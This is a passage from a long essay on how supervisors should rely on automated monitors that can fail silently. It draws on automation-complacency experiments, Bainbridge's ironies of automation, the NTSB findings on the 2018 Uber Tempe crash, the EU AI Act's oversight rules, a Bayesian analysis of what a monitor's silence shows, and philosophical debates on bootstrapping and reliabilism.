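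This is a simplification, and Bagheri and Jamieson's cost function may work differently. It may, for instance, penalize the tenth interruption of another task within a minute more than the first, in which case an intermediate rate of checking could be best. But the example shows how two sensible models can lead to different conclusions about whether reliability matters. It also means that the best checking rate in a laboratory task with brief faults may be a poor guide for someone supervising a ship or a chemical plant, where faults usually last until somebody deals with them.

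### Looking without noticing

So far, looking at a display has counted as checking it. *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (Duley, Westerman and colleagues, 1997) gives reason to doubt this. In the usual version of the flight simulation, the engine gauges and the tracking task are in different parts of the screen, so participants who are steering have to look away to see the engines. Duley and colleagues put the gauges on top of the tracking display. Participants then had the gauges in front of them whenever they steered, but they still missed failures of the automation.

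Participants still missed failures after this change, which suggests that looking elsewhere was not the only cause. They seem to have attended to the steering and ignored the gauges in the same place. Critics of Moray's argument see this as ordinary inattention, because the participants had already made the effort to look and still failed to take in what the gauges showed.

Moray's defenders can reply that checking a gauge takes mental effort as well as an eye movement. While someone reads the gauge and judges whether it is normal, they are not steering as well as they could. Putting the two displays together removes the eye movement but not the mental effort. The participants might still have been dividing their attention sensibly, even if no one could tell from where they looked.

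I think this reply is fair in principle. It leaves Moray's standard intact but makes it harder to apply, both for those who want to fault a supervisor and for those who want to defend one. Eye movements are the most direct evidence available of how often someone checks. If a look counts as a check only when the person also thinks about what they see, an experimenter can no longer establish from eye movements alone that someone checked often enough.

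### Measuring checks against full verification

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, measured checking without tracking eye movements. Their participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Fully verifying each diagnosis required consulting a specific set of readings. Participants had to call these readings up, so the experimenters could record what share of them each person consulted.

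Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than they needed to. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but participants who had seen it make mistakes during training checked more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least.

Bahner and colleagues measured the checking itself and compared it with a standard they had set in advance. This answers the complaint that researchers infer complacency from missed failures, and Parasuraman and Manzey regard the study as much better evidence of complacency for that reason. But Bahner's standard is how much checking a person needs to do to be certain, whereas Moray's is how much is worth doing. If an aid is nearly always right and a repair is urgent, consulting every reading every time may be worse than occasionally making the wrong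 repair. A person who does less than full verification may therefore still be checking at the best rate.

The difference between the two groups is harder to justify. They had the same aid and the same task, so the best amount of checking was the same for both. Yet one group checked more, so they cannot both have been eutactic. The same argument applies to the 1993 experiment, in which the constant and varying automation had the same average hit rate.

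Infrequent checking can be reasonable if "best" means best given what a person has reason to believe. Participants who had seen the aid fail had more evidence that it was fallible, so they had reason to check more. This reading seems more sensible for deciding whether to blame someone, because nobody can act on a failure rate they have no means of knowing. But it makes the standard depend on the supervisor's evidence. A supervisor who has good reason to believe, wrongly, that the monitor works can be eutactic while checking far too rarely for the monitor they actually have.

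### If nobody knows the failure rate

A more practical objection is that the formula requires a value for m, and a supervisor whose monitor can fail silently does not have one. The example assumed 5%, and without evidence for that figure, the resulting 4.1 hours is only a guess.

The square root limits the effect of a wrong estimate. If a supervisor's estimate of m is off by a factor of four in either direction, their interval will be off by a factor of two, and their total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. The same holds for errors in c and L. An error by a factor of ten raises the cost by 74%. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for many purposes, but mistaking a dead monitor for a working one is a hundredfold error in the example, and it makes the cost five times the minimum.

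A supervisor can also choose an interval without estimating the probability that the monitor works. In the example, the best interval is 1 hour if the monitor is dead and 10 hours if it is working. Checking about every 3.2 hours makes the total loss 74% higher than the minimum in either case, and any other interval has a higher worst-case percentage. To minimize the worst-case absolute increase instead, the supervisor would check about every 1.8 hours. Both choices are cautious, and evidence that the monitor works would justify longer intervals.

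The objection also applies to accusations of complacency. If nobody can estimate the best rate of checking, nobody can show that a supervisor checked too rarely, and "overreliance" is no easier to establish than eutactic (optimal) behaviour. An investigator who alleges overreliance needs at least a rough idea of how much reliance would have been right.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to judge whether a checking interval was reasonable. Suppose that comparing the Royal Majesty's GPS and Loran-C positions took $5 worth of an officer's time, and spread the $7 million loss evenly over the 33½ hours before the grounding. Then 33½ hours would have been the best interval between comparisons only if silent GPS failures occurred about once in 2,700 years of sailing. Spreading the loss evenly is crude, because it came all at once at the end. But even if the result is wrong by a factor of a hundred,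 the officers would have needed good reason to expect no more than one such failure in 27 years from a receiver with an exposed antenna cable.

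## The case that responsibility lies with designers and employers

The people who installed the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and programmed its autopilot did so before the voyage, with more time to think than the ship's officers had. The third view of unchecked reliance holds that people like these carry most of the responsibility when a supervisor misses a failure. Someone who holds this view can agree that the supervisor looked too seldom, but would place most of the fault with whoever set up a job that predictably leads people to do so.

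### Bainbridge's impossible task

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators must do the rest, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

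Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot watch for rare faults by eye, so an automatic alarm with a sound has to do it.

She then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Operators may not, because they do not watch automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers have tried to make them pay attention by requiring them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

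Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious: a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. In a complicated process, the operator may not know what correct behaviour looks like without special training or displays. If a computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company thought inadequate.

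Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use, and an operator who has to take over probably faces unusual conditions that call for more skill than normal. The most successful automation rarely needs anyone to intervene, so it may require the largest investment in training.

Nearly all of Bainbridge's remedies are jobs for designers and managers. Operators who must notice a rare event quickly may need "alarms on alarms", although too many flashing lights will confuse them. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted the automatic system to watch for unusual corrections. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A monitor that always did so would never fail silently, so its supervisor could trust its silence. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge insisted on a reliable automatic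 response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

The word "impossible" overstates the evidence, which better supports the claim that people are unreliable at watching for rare failures, and more so when they have other work. The students in the 1989 FAA study still caught most conflicts over two hours of watching. Operators can also often check a computer's results without following its reasoning, as when a navigator compares a GPS position with one from another instrument.

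The weaker claim, that most people sometimes fail at the task, is enough to support Bainbridge's criticism of designers. An engineer who knew that a valve stuck one time in ten would not make it the only safeguard against an explosion, and a person who sometimes misses things should not be the only safeguard either. But the weaker claim does not excuse every supervisor who misses something, because a task that most people sometimes fail at is not impossible.

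### From pilot error to design error

The idea that design causes many human errors is older than Bainbridge's paper. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the Second World War. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army's air force, studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and pilots hurrying to land were retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. After he and others redesigned cockpit controls in this way, such "pilot errors" almost disappeared.

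Neville Moray helped bring this approach to the study of automation. He and John Senders, who had studied how people watch dials, organised a NATO conference on human error. In a paper for it, David Woods urged researchers to examine the design that induced an error, not just the error itself. Moray and Inagaki applied the same idea to automation when they objected that the word "complacent" blames operators for what may be bad design.

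Blaming the design requires evidence that the same people would do better with a different one. The 1993 flight-simulation experiment comes close to providing it, because participants caught far more of the automation's misses when its reliability varied than when it was constant. Participants did not choose how the automation behaved, yet its behaviour accounted for most of the difference in how many misses they caught.

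Some researchers go further and argue that an accident is always a failure of the whole system, so nobody can attribute it to one person's error. Read and colleagues defend a version of this view, pointing out that people in a complex organisation act on local knowledge without seeing the whole.

Designers and managers also work under constraints, including deadlines, budgets and gaps in their knowledge. If working within a complex system excuses the officer on watch, it also excuses the engineer who designed the console. A case against designers and employers therefore needs more specific evidence, for example that they knew more than the supervisor about how the system could fail, or could have fixed it more easily.

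### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety and human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel attacked the concept of complacency itself. It was their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday idea that has passed into science without proper testing. They argued that people who use folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things they can measure. They also argued that such models cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

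In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supported each concept, and that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, physiological recordings and questionnaires, and could distinguish them from performance. They also argued that distinguishing between the concepts was useful in practice, since an operator who has lost track of events needs different help from one who has too much to do.

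This reply defends the concept of complacency less well than it defends the other concepts. It applies to complacency mainly through trust, and how much people say they trust automation is a poor guide to how well they monitor it. Experiments that measure checking directly provide a better defence.

Many accident investigations can fairly be accused of relabelling. If an investigator knows only that a crew missed a failure, calling the crew complacent does not explain why they missed it. But Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where controllers looked, and Bahner and colleagues counted the readings that people consulted. These measurements could have shown that the people who missed failures had checked as much as everyone else, so the researchers were not just renaming the misses.

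The concept of complacency can also be falsified. The FAA researchers expected signs of it in 1989 and found few, and Bagheri and Jamieson rejected it as the explanation for their participants' poor monitoring. The charge that it can't be falsified does hold when somebody alleges complacency without saying how much checking would have been enough, because any missed failure can then count as evidence for complacency and no amount of checking can count against it.

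The best-supported complaint is that the concept of complacency has been stretched. Aerossurance notes that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in an analysis of British track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005, present in 75% of them. A scheme that investigators use to classify human factors in accidents lists complacency without defining it. Experiments in which people supervise simulated engine gauges cannot support a diagnosis of complacency in track workers, because walking beside a railway line while trains are running has little in common with that task.

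The term "complacency" can therefore still describe a measured shortfall in checking, but an investigator cannot conclude from an accident alone that complacency caused it. Even measuring a shortfall does not establish who is responsible for it.

### Why blame falls on the nearest human

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the operator of a highly automated system for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argued, the operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

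The operator is easy to blame because they were present and their failure to act came last, so it is the easiest failure to imagine going differently. The decisions that put them in that position were made earlier, and many people may have shared in them. But Elish's argument describes a tendency and does not show that any particular operator is blameless. Judging that requires comparing what the operator could control with what everyone else could.

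### The Uber crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 allows such a comparison. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a Volvo that it had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, based on the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator:

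| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Identifies an imminent collision but suppresses braking, with no alert | Looking down |
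| About 1 second | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Steers left |

The vehicle struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

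Uber's engineers had built a delay into the system's emergency response because they were worried about false alarms. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not alert the operator that this second had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

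An alert at the start of that second would probably have made little difference. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact and had only just begun to steer when the vehicle hit Herzberg.

The Volvo's own safety equipment might well have prevented the collision. The vehicle came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 50 metres away. A driver who braked fully one second after the warning would have stopped within about 42 metres, including the 20 travelled before braking. Even if the driver did nothing, the automatic braking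 avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, so her failure was in not watching the road when no alert sounded.

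Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, who had to record events on a tablet as well as watch the road. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported an infraction. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

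The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, and it traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

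The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This could be criticised as relabelling, since the camera had already shown how long she looked away. The term also implies that her experience with the automation led her to do it. It may have, because she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. But the camera also showed her looking at and handling something in the console before she reached a public road, which looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of vigilance.

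### How the criminal case ended

Unlike the NTSB, prosecutors assign blame. They declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

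The operator's lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If so, a program she used for work was drawing her attention from the road. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That description was less accurate by then, because Uber had also given the operator the second crew member's work.

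The outcome fits Elish's argument in that only the person in the driver's seat faced criminal charges. But Elish was concerned with operators who had little control, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the collision by watching the road. She had a clear view, she knew from her training that the system had limitations, and Uber had banned phones.

Uber's decisions left little to prevent Herzberg's death once Vasquez's attention lapsed. The company knew that some operators used phones, yet it had removed the second crew member and switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Bainbridge had argued that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response. Either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would probably have prevented the death, so neither Vasquez nor Uber can use the other's failure as an excuse.

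### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers use to select job applicants. It places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

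Article 14 therefore requires providers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware, but does not directly require overseers to do so. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An employer could still make staying aware part of an overseer's job description and hold the overseer to it after something goes wrong.

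These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as employment, but an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

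### Whether a duty to stay aware can bind

A supervisor can know that people over-rely on machines without knowing whether a particular monitor is working. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that they need to act and have enough control to do so. Awareness of automation bias doesn't give them that understanding or control. Without both, Gaube and colleagues warn, an organisation may give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

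Holding operators responsible may not change how they behave. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, all the participants had been warned about their automated aid, but most still did not verify it fully.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The radiologist can catch the tool's error on a particular scan by reading it, but it is much harder for one person to tell whether the tool has become less accurate.

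Suppose the tool normally misses 5% of bleeds and the radiologist sees 40 bleeds a year. The radiologist should expect 2 misses a year, or 4 if the tool's miss rate has doubled. But a tool that has not changed will miss 4 or more in about one year out of seven, so the radiologist could not be confident that anything was wrong. A hospital network with 2,000 bleeds a year would see the expected misses rise from 100 to 200, which would be hard to mistake for chance. Gaube and colleagues therefore make the radiologist responsible for correcting individual reports, and make people who can see results from many cases responsible for detecting this kind of decline.

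A supervisor's duty to stay aware extends only as far as what they can do. They can keep in mind that the monitor may have failed, look at the process directly if they have access to it, and tell their employer if they have no way to test the monitor. The same applies to people who supervise AI agents through a second model. Requiring more of supervisors would only assign them the blame in advance. Once they have done what they can, responsibility for the remaining risk lies with whoever could have provided a test and did not.

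### When a check was cheap

If supervisors can be excused because they lacked the means to check a monitor, having the means can count against them. A navigator with a second positioning instrument within reach can compare its reading with the first in a minute. If the ship's safety may depend on that comparison, a badly designed console does not fully excuse the navigator for never making it.

Bainbridge's argument still applies, because a check that is easy to make once can be hard to keep making. After hundreds of comparisons that found nothing, people tend to stop making them or to write down the numbers without thinking. An employer can help by scheduling the check, providing time for it and monitoring whether people do it. If the employer does all this and the supervisor still skips the check, most of the case against the employer disappears. If the employer has never mentioned the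 check, the supervisor may still be at fault, but the employer shares the responsibility.

How the supervisor missed the failure also matters. Watching a road for hours while a machine drives takes sustained effort, and anyone's attention will eventually wander. An operator who watched the road but failed to notice a dark figure after 40 uneventful minutes could reasonably say that Uber had given her a job that people do badly. That excuses much less of what Vasquez did, because she was looking down for a third of the drive.

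## What silence and a good record show about a monitor

Some supervisors cannot test their monitor because they have no second instrument to compare it with and cannot safely create a hazard to see whether it signals. They can judge it only by its behavior so far, which is usually a long silence. If that silence is all they have learned, they should trust the monitor slightly less after a hundred quiet shifts than on the first day, although most people would trust it more.

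### How silence changes the odds

A dead monitor is silent in every shift. A working one sometimes sounds, either because there is a hazard or by mistake. Silence is therefore a little more likely if the monitor is dead, so it counts slightly against the monitor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. The supervisor takes the odds that the monitor works and multiplies them by

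(chance of silence if it works) / (chance of silence if it is dead).

Suppose the supervisor starts out 95% confident that the monitor works, which is odds of 19 to 1. A hazard occurs in 1 shift in 1,000. A working monitor signals 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the hazard-free shifts, so its chance of sounding in any one shift is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089.

A working monitor is silent through a shift with probability 0.98911, while a dead monitor is silent with probability 1. Each silent shift therefore multiplies the odds that the monitor is working by 0.98911. One silent shift lowers the odds only from 19 to 1 to about 18.8 to 1. A hundred multiply them by about 0.335, which leaves about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86. After 269 silent shifts, the monitor is about as likely to be dead as working.

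False alarms account for nearly all of this effect. About 92% of a working monitor's alarms would be false, so the supervisor has mainly noticed the absence of false alarms. If a working monitor never gave false alarms, its chance of sounding in a shift would be only 0.0009, and silence would be almost no evidence about whether the monitor works. A hundred silent shifts would lower the probability that it works from 0.95 to 0.946, and it would take about nine years of silent daily shifts to lower it to a half.

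An engineer who removes false alarms therefore removes most of the supervisor's evidence that the monitor is alive. In the example, any alarm, true or false, proves that the monitor was working when it sounded. At the outset, the supervisor has a 63% chance of hearing at least one alarm in the next hundred shifts, which would make her certain the monitor was working at that point, and a 37% chance of hearing nothing, which would lower her confidence to 0.86. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 0.95, her starting confidence, so silence can lower her confidence only because an alarm would have raised it.

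A real alarm doesn't always show that the whole monitor works. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast shows that its sensor, circuit and horn all work, but one that goes off because of a loose wire shows only that the horn does. This evidence also goes out of date. If a monitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing permanently in each shift, then after an alarm and a hundred silent shifts, the probability that it still works is about 0.91. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had shown on earlier voyages that it could catch a bad GPS position, but not that it could still do so after the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

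### A perfect record with nothing in it

A supervisor may also have checked the process every shift and confirmed that nothing was wrong, so that the monitor has been right a hundred times out of a hundred. This hardly helps, because a working monitor is silent in 99% of shifts without a hazard and a dead one is silent in all of them. A hundred confirmed silences leave the probability that the monitor works at 0.87, instead of 0.86 from silence alone. If a working monitor never gives false alarms, the probability stays at exactly 0.95, because a working monitor and a dead one would have produced identical records.

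If the supervisor finds a hazard by other means while the monitor is silent, that is much stronger evidence that the monitor is dead. A working monitor misses only a tenth of hazards and a dead one misses them all, so a miss is ten times as likely if the monitor is dead.

| What the supervisor knows after 100 shifts | Probability of working, 1% false alarms | Probability of working, no false alarms |
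|---|---|---|
| The monitor was silent throughout | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| It was silent, and every shift was safe | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| It was silent, and one shift had a hazard | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Silence is still evidence that the process is safe, even though it is also evidence that the monitor doesn't work. If the probability that the monitor works is 0.86, the chance of a hazard in the next silent shift is about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 without a monitor.

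All of these figures depend on the supervisor's initial 95% confidence, which silence can only reduce. A supervisor who started at 50% would be at 25% after a hundred silent shifts. Any confidence in an untested monitor that has never sounded must therefore come from something other than its silence. Philosophers have argued over whether such confidence needs a source at all, and their standard example is a dashboard instrument.

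### The driver who certifies her own fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no reason to think it reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes the case, she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From this she infers that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable, without ever having looked in the tank.

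Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge happens to be reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and reasoning. Each of her steps therefore meets the reliabilist's standard, yet hardly anyone would call her conclusion justified. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping.

A supervisor might write in a logbook at the end of every shift that the monitor was silent, that nothing was therefore wrong, and that the monitor was therefore right. After a hundred shifts, the log contains a hundred correct silences, but the supervisor judged each one correct only because the monitor was silent.

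In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a way to identify this mistake, which he called epistemic feedback. It occurs when a conclusion is more probable given the beliefs someone formed along the way than given what they originally observed. In the monitor example, the probability that the monitor works is still 0.95 given only that a hundred shifts were safe, but it is 0.86 given the hundred shifts of silence that the supervisor observed. The log makes the monitor look more reliable than the evidence does because the supervisor recorded silent shifts as safe ones.

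### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem facing reliabilism also arises for any theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before that person has any justification for thinking the source reliable.

*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses another, shorter example of Cohen's. Cohen is buying a table for his son, who worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not white with red lights shining on it. The logic is sound, but the son has learned nothing about the lighting. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. He thought that if a theory makes such knowledge this easy to get, perhaps nobody knew the table was red in the first place.

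A monitor's silence slightly raises the chance that it has missed a hazard. Before a shift begins, the chance that a hazard will occur and the monitor will miss it is 1 in 6,897. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 1 in 6,825 once the supervisor knows that the monitor was silent. It rises because silence rules out the shifts in which the monitor sounds, and no hazard is missed in those shifts. The supervisor is therefore wrong to reason that the monitor is silent, so there is no hazard, so the monitor is not silently missing one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant*, Roger White proved the general result in 2006, showing that an appearance lowers the probability that this very appearance is not misleading.

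Some philosophers still defend arguments of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes one defence, which holds that an argument can justify its conclusion for someone who has no doubts but cannot resolve the doubts of someone who has them. Even if that is right, such an argument is of little use to a supervisor who has to satisfy an inspector, because the inspector is visiting out of doubt.

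### Why Roxanne could never have found a fault

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Michael Titelbaum explains what is wrong with bootstrapping by appealing to the old idea that an investigation cannot support a conclusion it could not have counted against. He points out that Roxanne knows before she starts that whatever the gauge reads, she will conclude that it matches the tank. Even if the gauge were stuck, she would record a match every day.

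He calls this a no-lose investigation and gives three conditions for it. The person has no justification for the claim at the start. They also know that the investigation will not justify them in rejecting the claim, and that it will justify them in believing the claim if it is true. He argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification would allow an investigation that meets all three conditions.

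He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester obeys, and his stories happen to be true. The king still learns nothing, because he would have heard much the same stories either way.

Some monitors have a status light that reads "system OK". David Barnett describes a similar case in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013). A traveller, Raymond, visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. But every knave would also have said yes, and so would half the fools. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the islander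 is a knight only from one in three to two in five. The status light is better evidence than this only if a dead monitor would be less likely to show "system OK".

Roxanne could check the gauge with a dipstick. Because the dipstick might disagree with the gauge, agreement would be some evidence that the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who recommend independent checks seldom explain what makes a check independent. In practice, a fault that would silence a monitor should not also make the check agree with it. The Royal Majesty's position alarm did not meet this requirement, because losing the GPS signal also made the two positions it compared agree. The Loran-C did not depend on the GPS, so it could serve as an independent check.

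### The case for trusting by default

*Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) sets out the difficulty with requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they trust it. People cannot find out that perception is reliable without using perception, and memory raises the same problem. The requirement would therefore prevent them from ever starting, but dropping it seems to allow bootstrapping. James van Cleve argued in 2003 that theories on which no source can justify beliefs on its own lead to scepticism about nearly everything.

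One solution is to let people trust a source by default until they have a reason to doubt it. The American philosopher Tyler Burge defends such a principle for what people tell each other. As Graham (2018) puts it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person is entitled to accept something that they understand and that is presented to them as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. They need no evidence that the speaker is honest or well informed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that a person need not understand or recognise the facts their entitlement depends on, so small children and animals can know things too.

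Default trust also describes fairly well how people work. A supervisor taking over a control room for the first time relies on dozens of instruments within the first minute, and it seems harsh to call all of that reliance unreasonable.

But Burge's principle does not extend easily to a silent alarm. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), the principle depends partly on a default entitlement to rely on the source's rationality, and an alarm has none. Unlike a program that displays "no faults found", a silent alarm also presents nothing as true, and it may be silent only because it has stopped working.

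The threat of scepticism is a weaker argument for trusting alarms than for trusting eyesight. *Warrant for Nothing* (Wright, 2004) also defends a warrant that needs no evidence, but applies it to "cornerstones", assumptions on which a whole area of belief depends. If people had to give up the assumption that perception is generally reliable, they would have nothing left to check perception with. A supervisor who stops trusting one alarm can still read gauges and ask the maintenance staff, and still knows most of what they knew before.

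### Two consoles, one dead monitor

Suppose two supervisors sit at identical, silent consoles, one with a working monitor and the other with a dead one. A reliabilist may conclude that the first supervisor is justified in believing that all is well and the second is not, although neither can tell whose monitor works. Justification is then partly a matter of luck. Beddor (2026) acknowledges this consequence in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, and some philosophers find it disconcerting. Others separate justification from blame, so that the supervisor with the dead monitor has an unjustified belief but has done nothing wrong. This seems fair after an accident, but it does not help either supervisor decide whether to check for trouble.

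The dead monitor may even pass the reliabilist's test. Most reliabilists count a process as reliable if it produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. If the hazard is rare, someone who takes a dead monitor's silence to mean there is no hazard will nearly always be right. In most homes, for example, a smoke detector with no battery would pass the test.

Robert Nozick's condition of sensitivity, which Beddor also describes, fits monitors better. Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would not still believe it, by the same method, if it were false. If there were a hazard, a supervisor with a working monitor that catches 90% of hazards would usually stop believing that all was well, but a supervisor with a dead monitor would go on believing it. A supervisor wants sensitivity from a monitor but cannot tell from its silence whether they have it.

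Reliabilists must also decide which process to assess. A supervisor who trusts an alarm's silence may be following a reliable process if it is described as relying on a good make of alarm, but an unreliable one if it is described as relying on this particular alarm since its cable came loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the generality problem, perhaps the most widely discussed objection to the theory. For a monitor, it is the difference between how well the model generally performs and whether a particular unit is working at the time.

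### What counts as a reason for doubt

Both Burge and the reliabilists allow doubts to override default trust, so it matters what counts as a reason for doubt. A lack of evidence that the monitor works cannot count, because default trust would then never apply. If the general knowledge that monitors can fail silently counts, default trust never applies to monitors. If it does not count, the officers of the Royal Majesty were entitled to rely on the GPS until something looked wrong, and they would have lost that entitlement at the latest when the lookouts reported the red lights on Nantucket.

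Silence can become a reason for doubt. If a working monitor gives a false alarm about once in a hundred shifts, a supervisor who has heard nothing for a year has good reason to investigate, however much they trusted the monitor by default. But if the monitor never gives false alarms, the silence never becomes suspicious, and the supervisor may go on trusting the monitor by default for years after it has stopped working.

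### The case for evidence first

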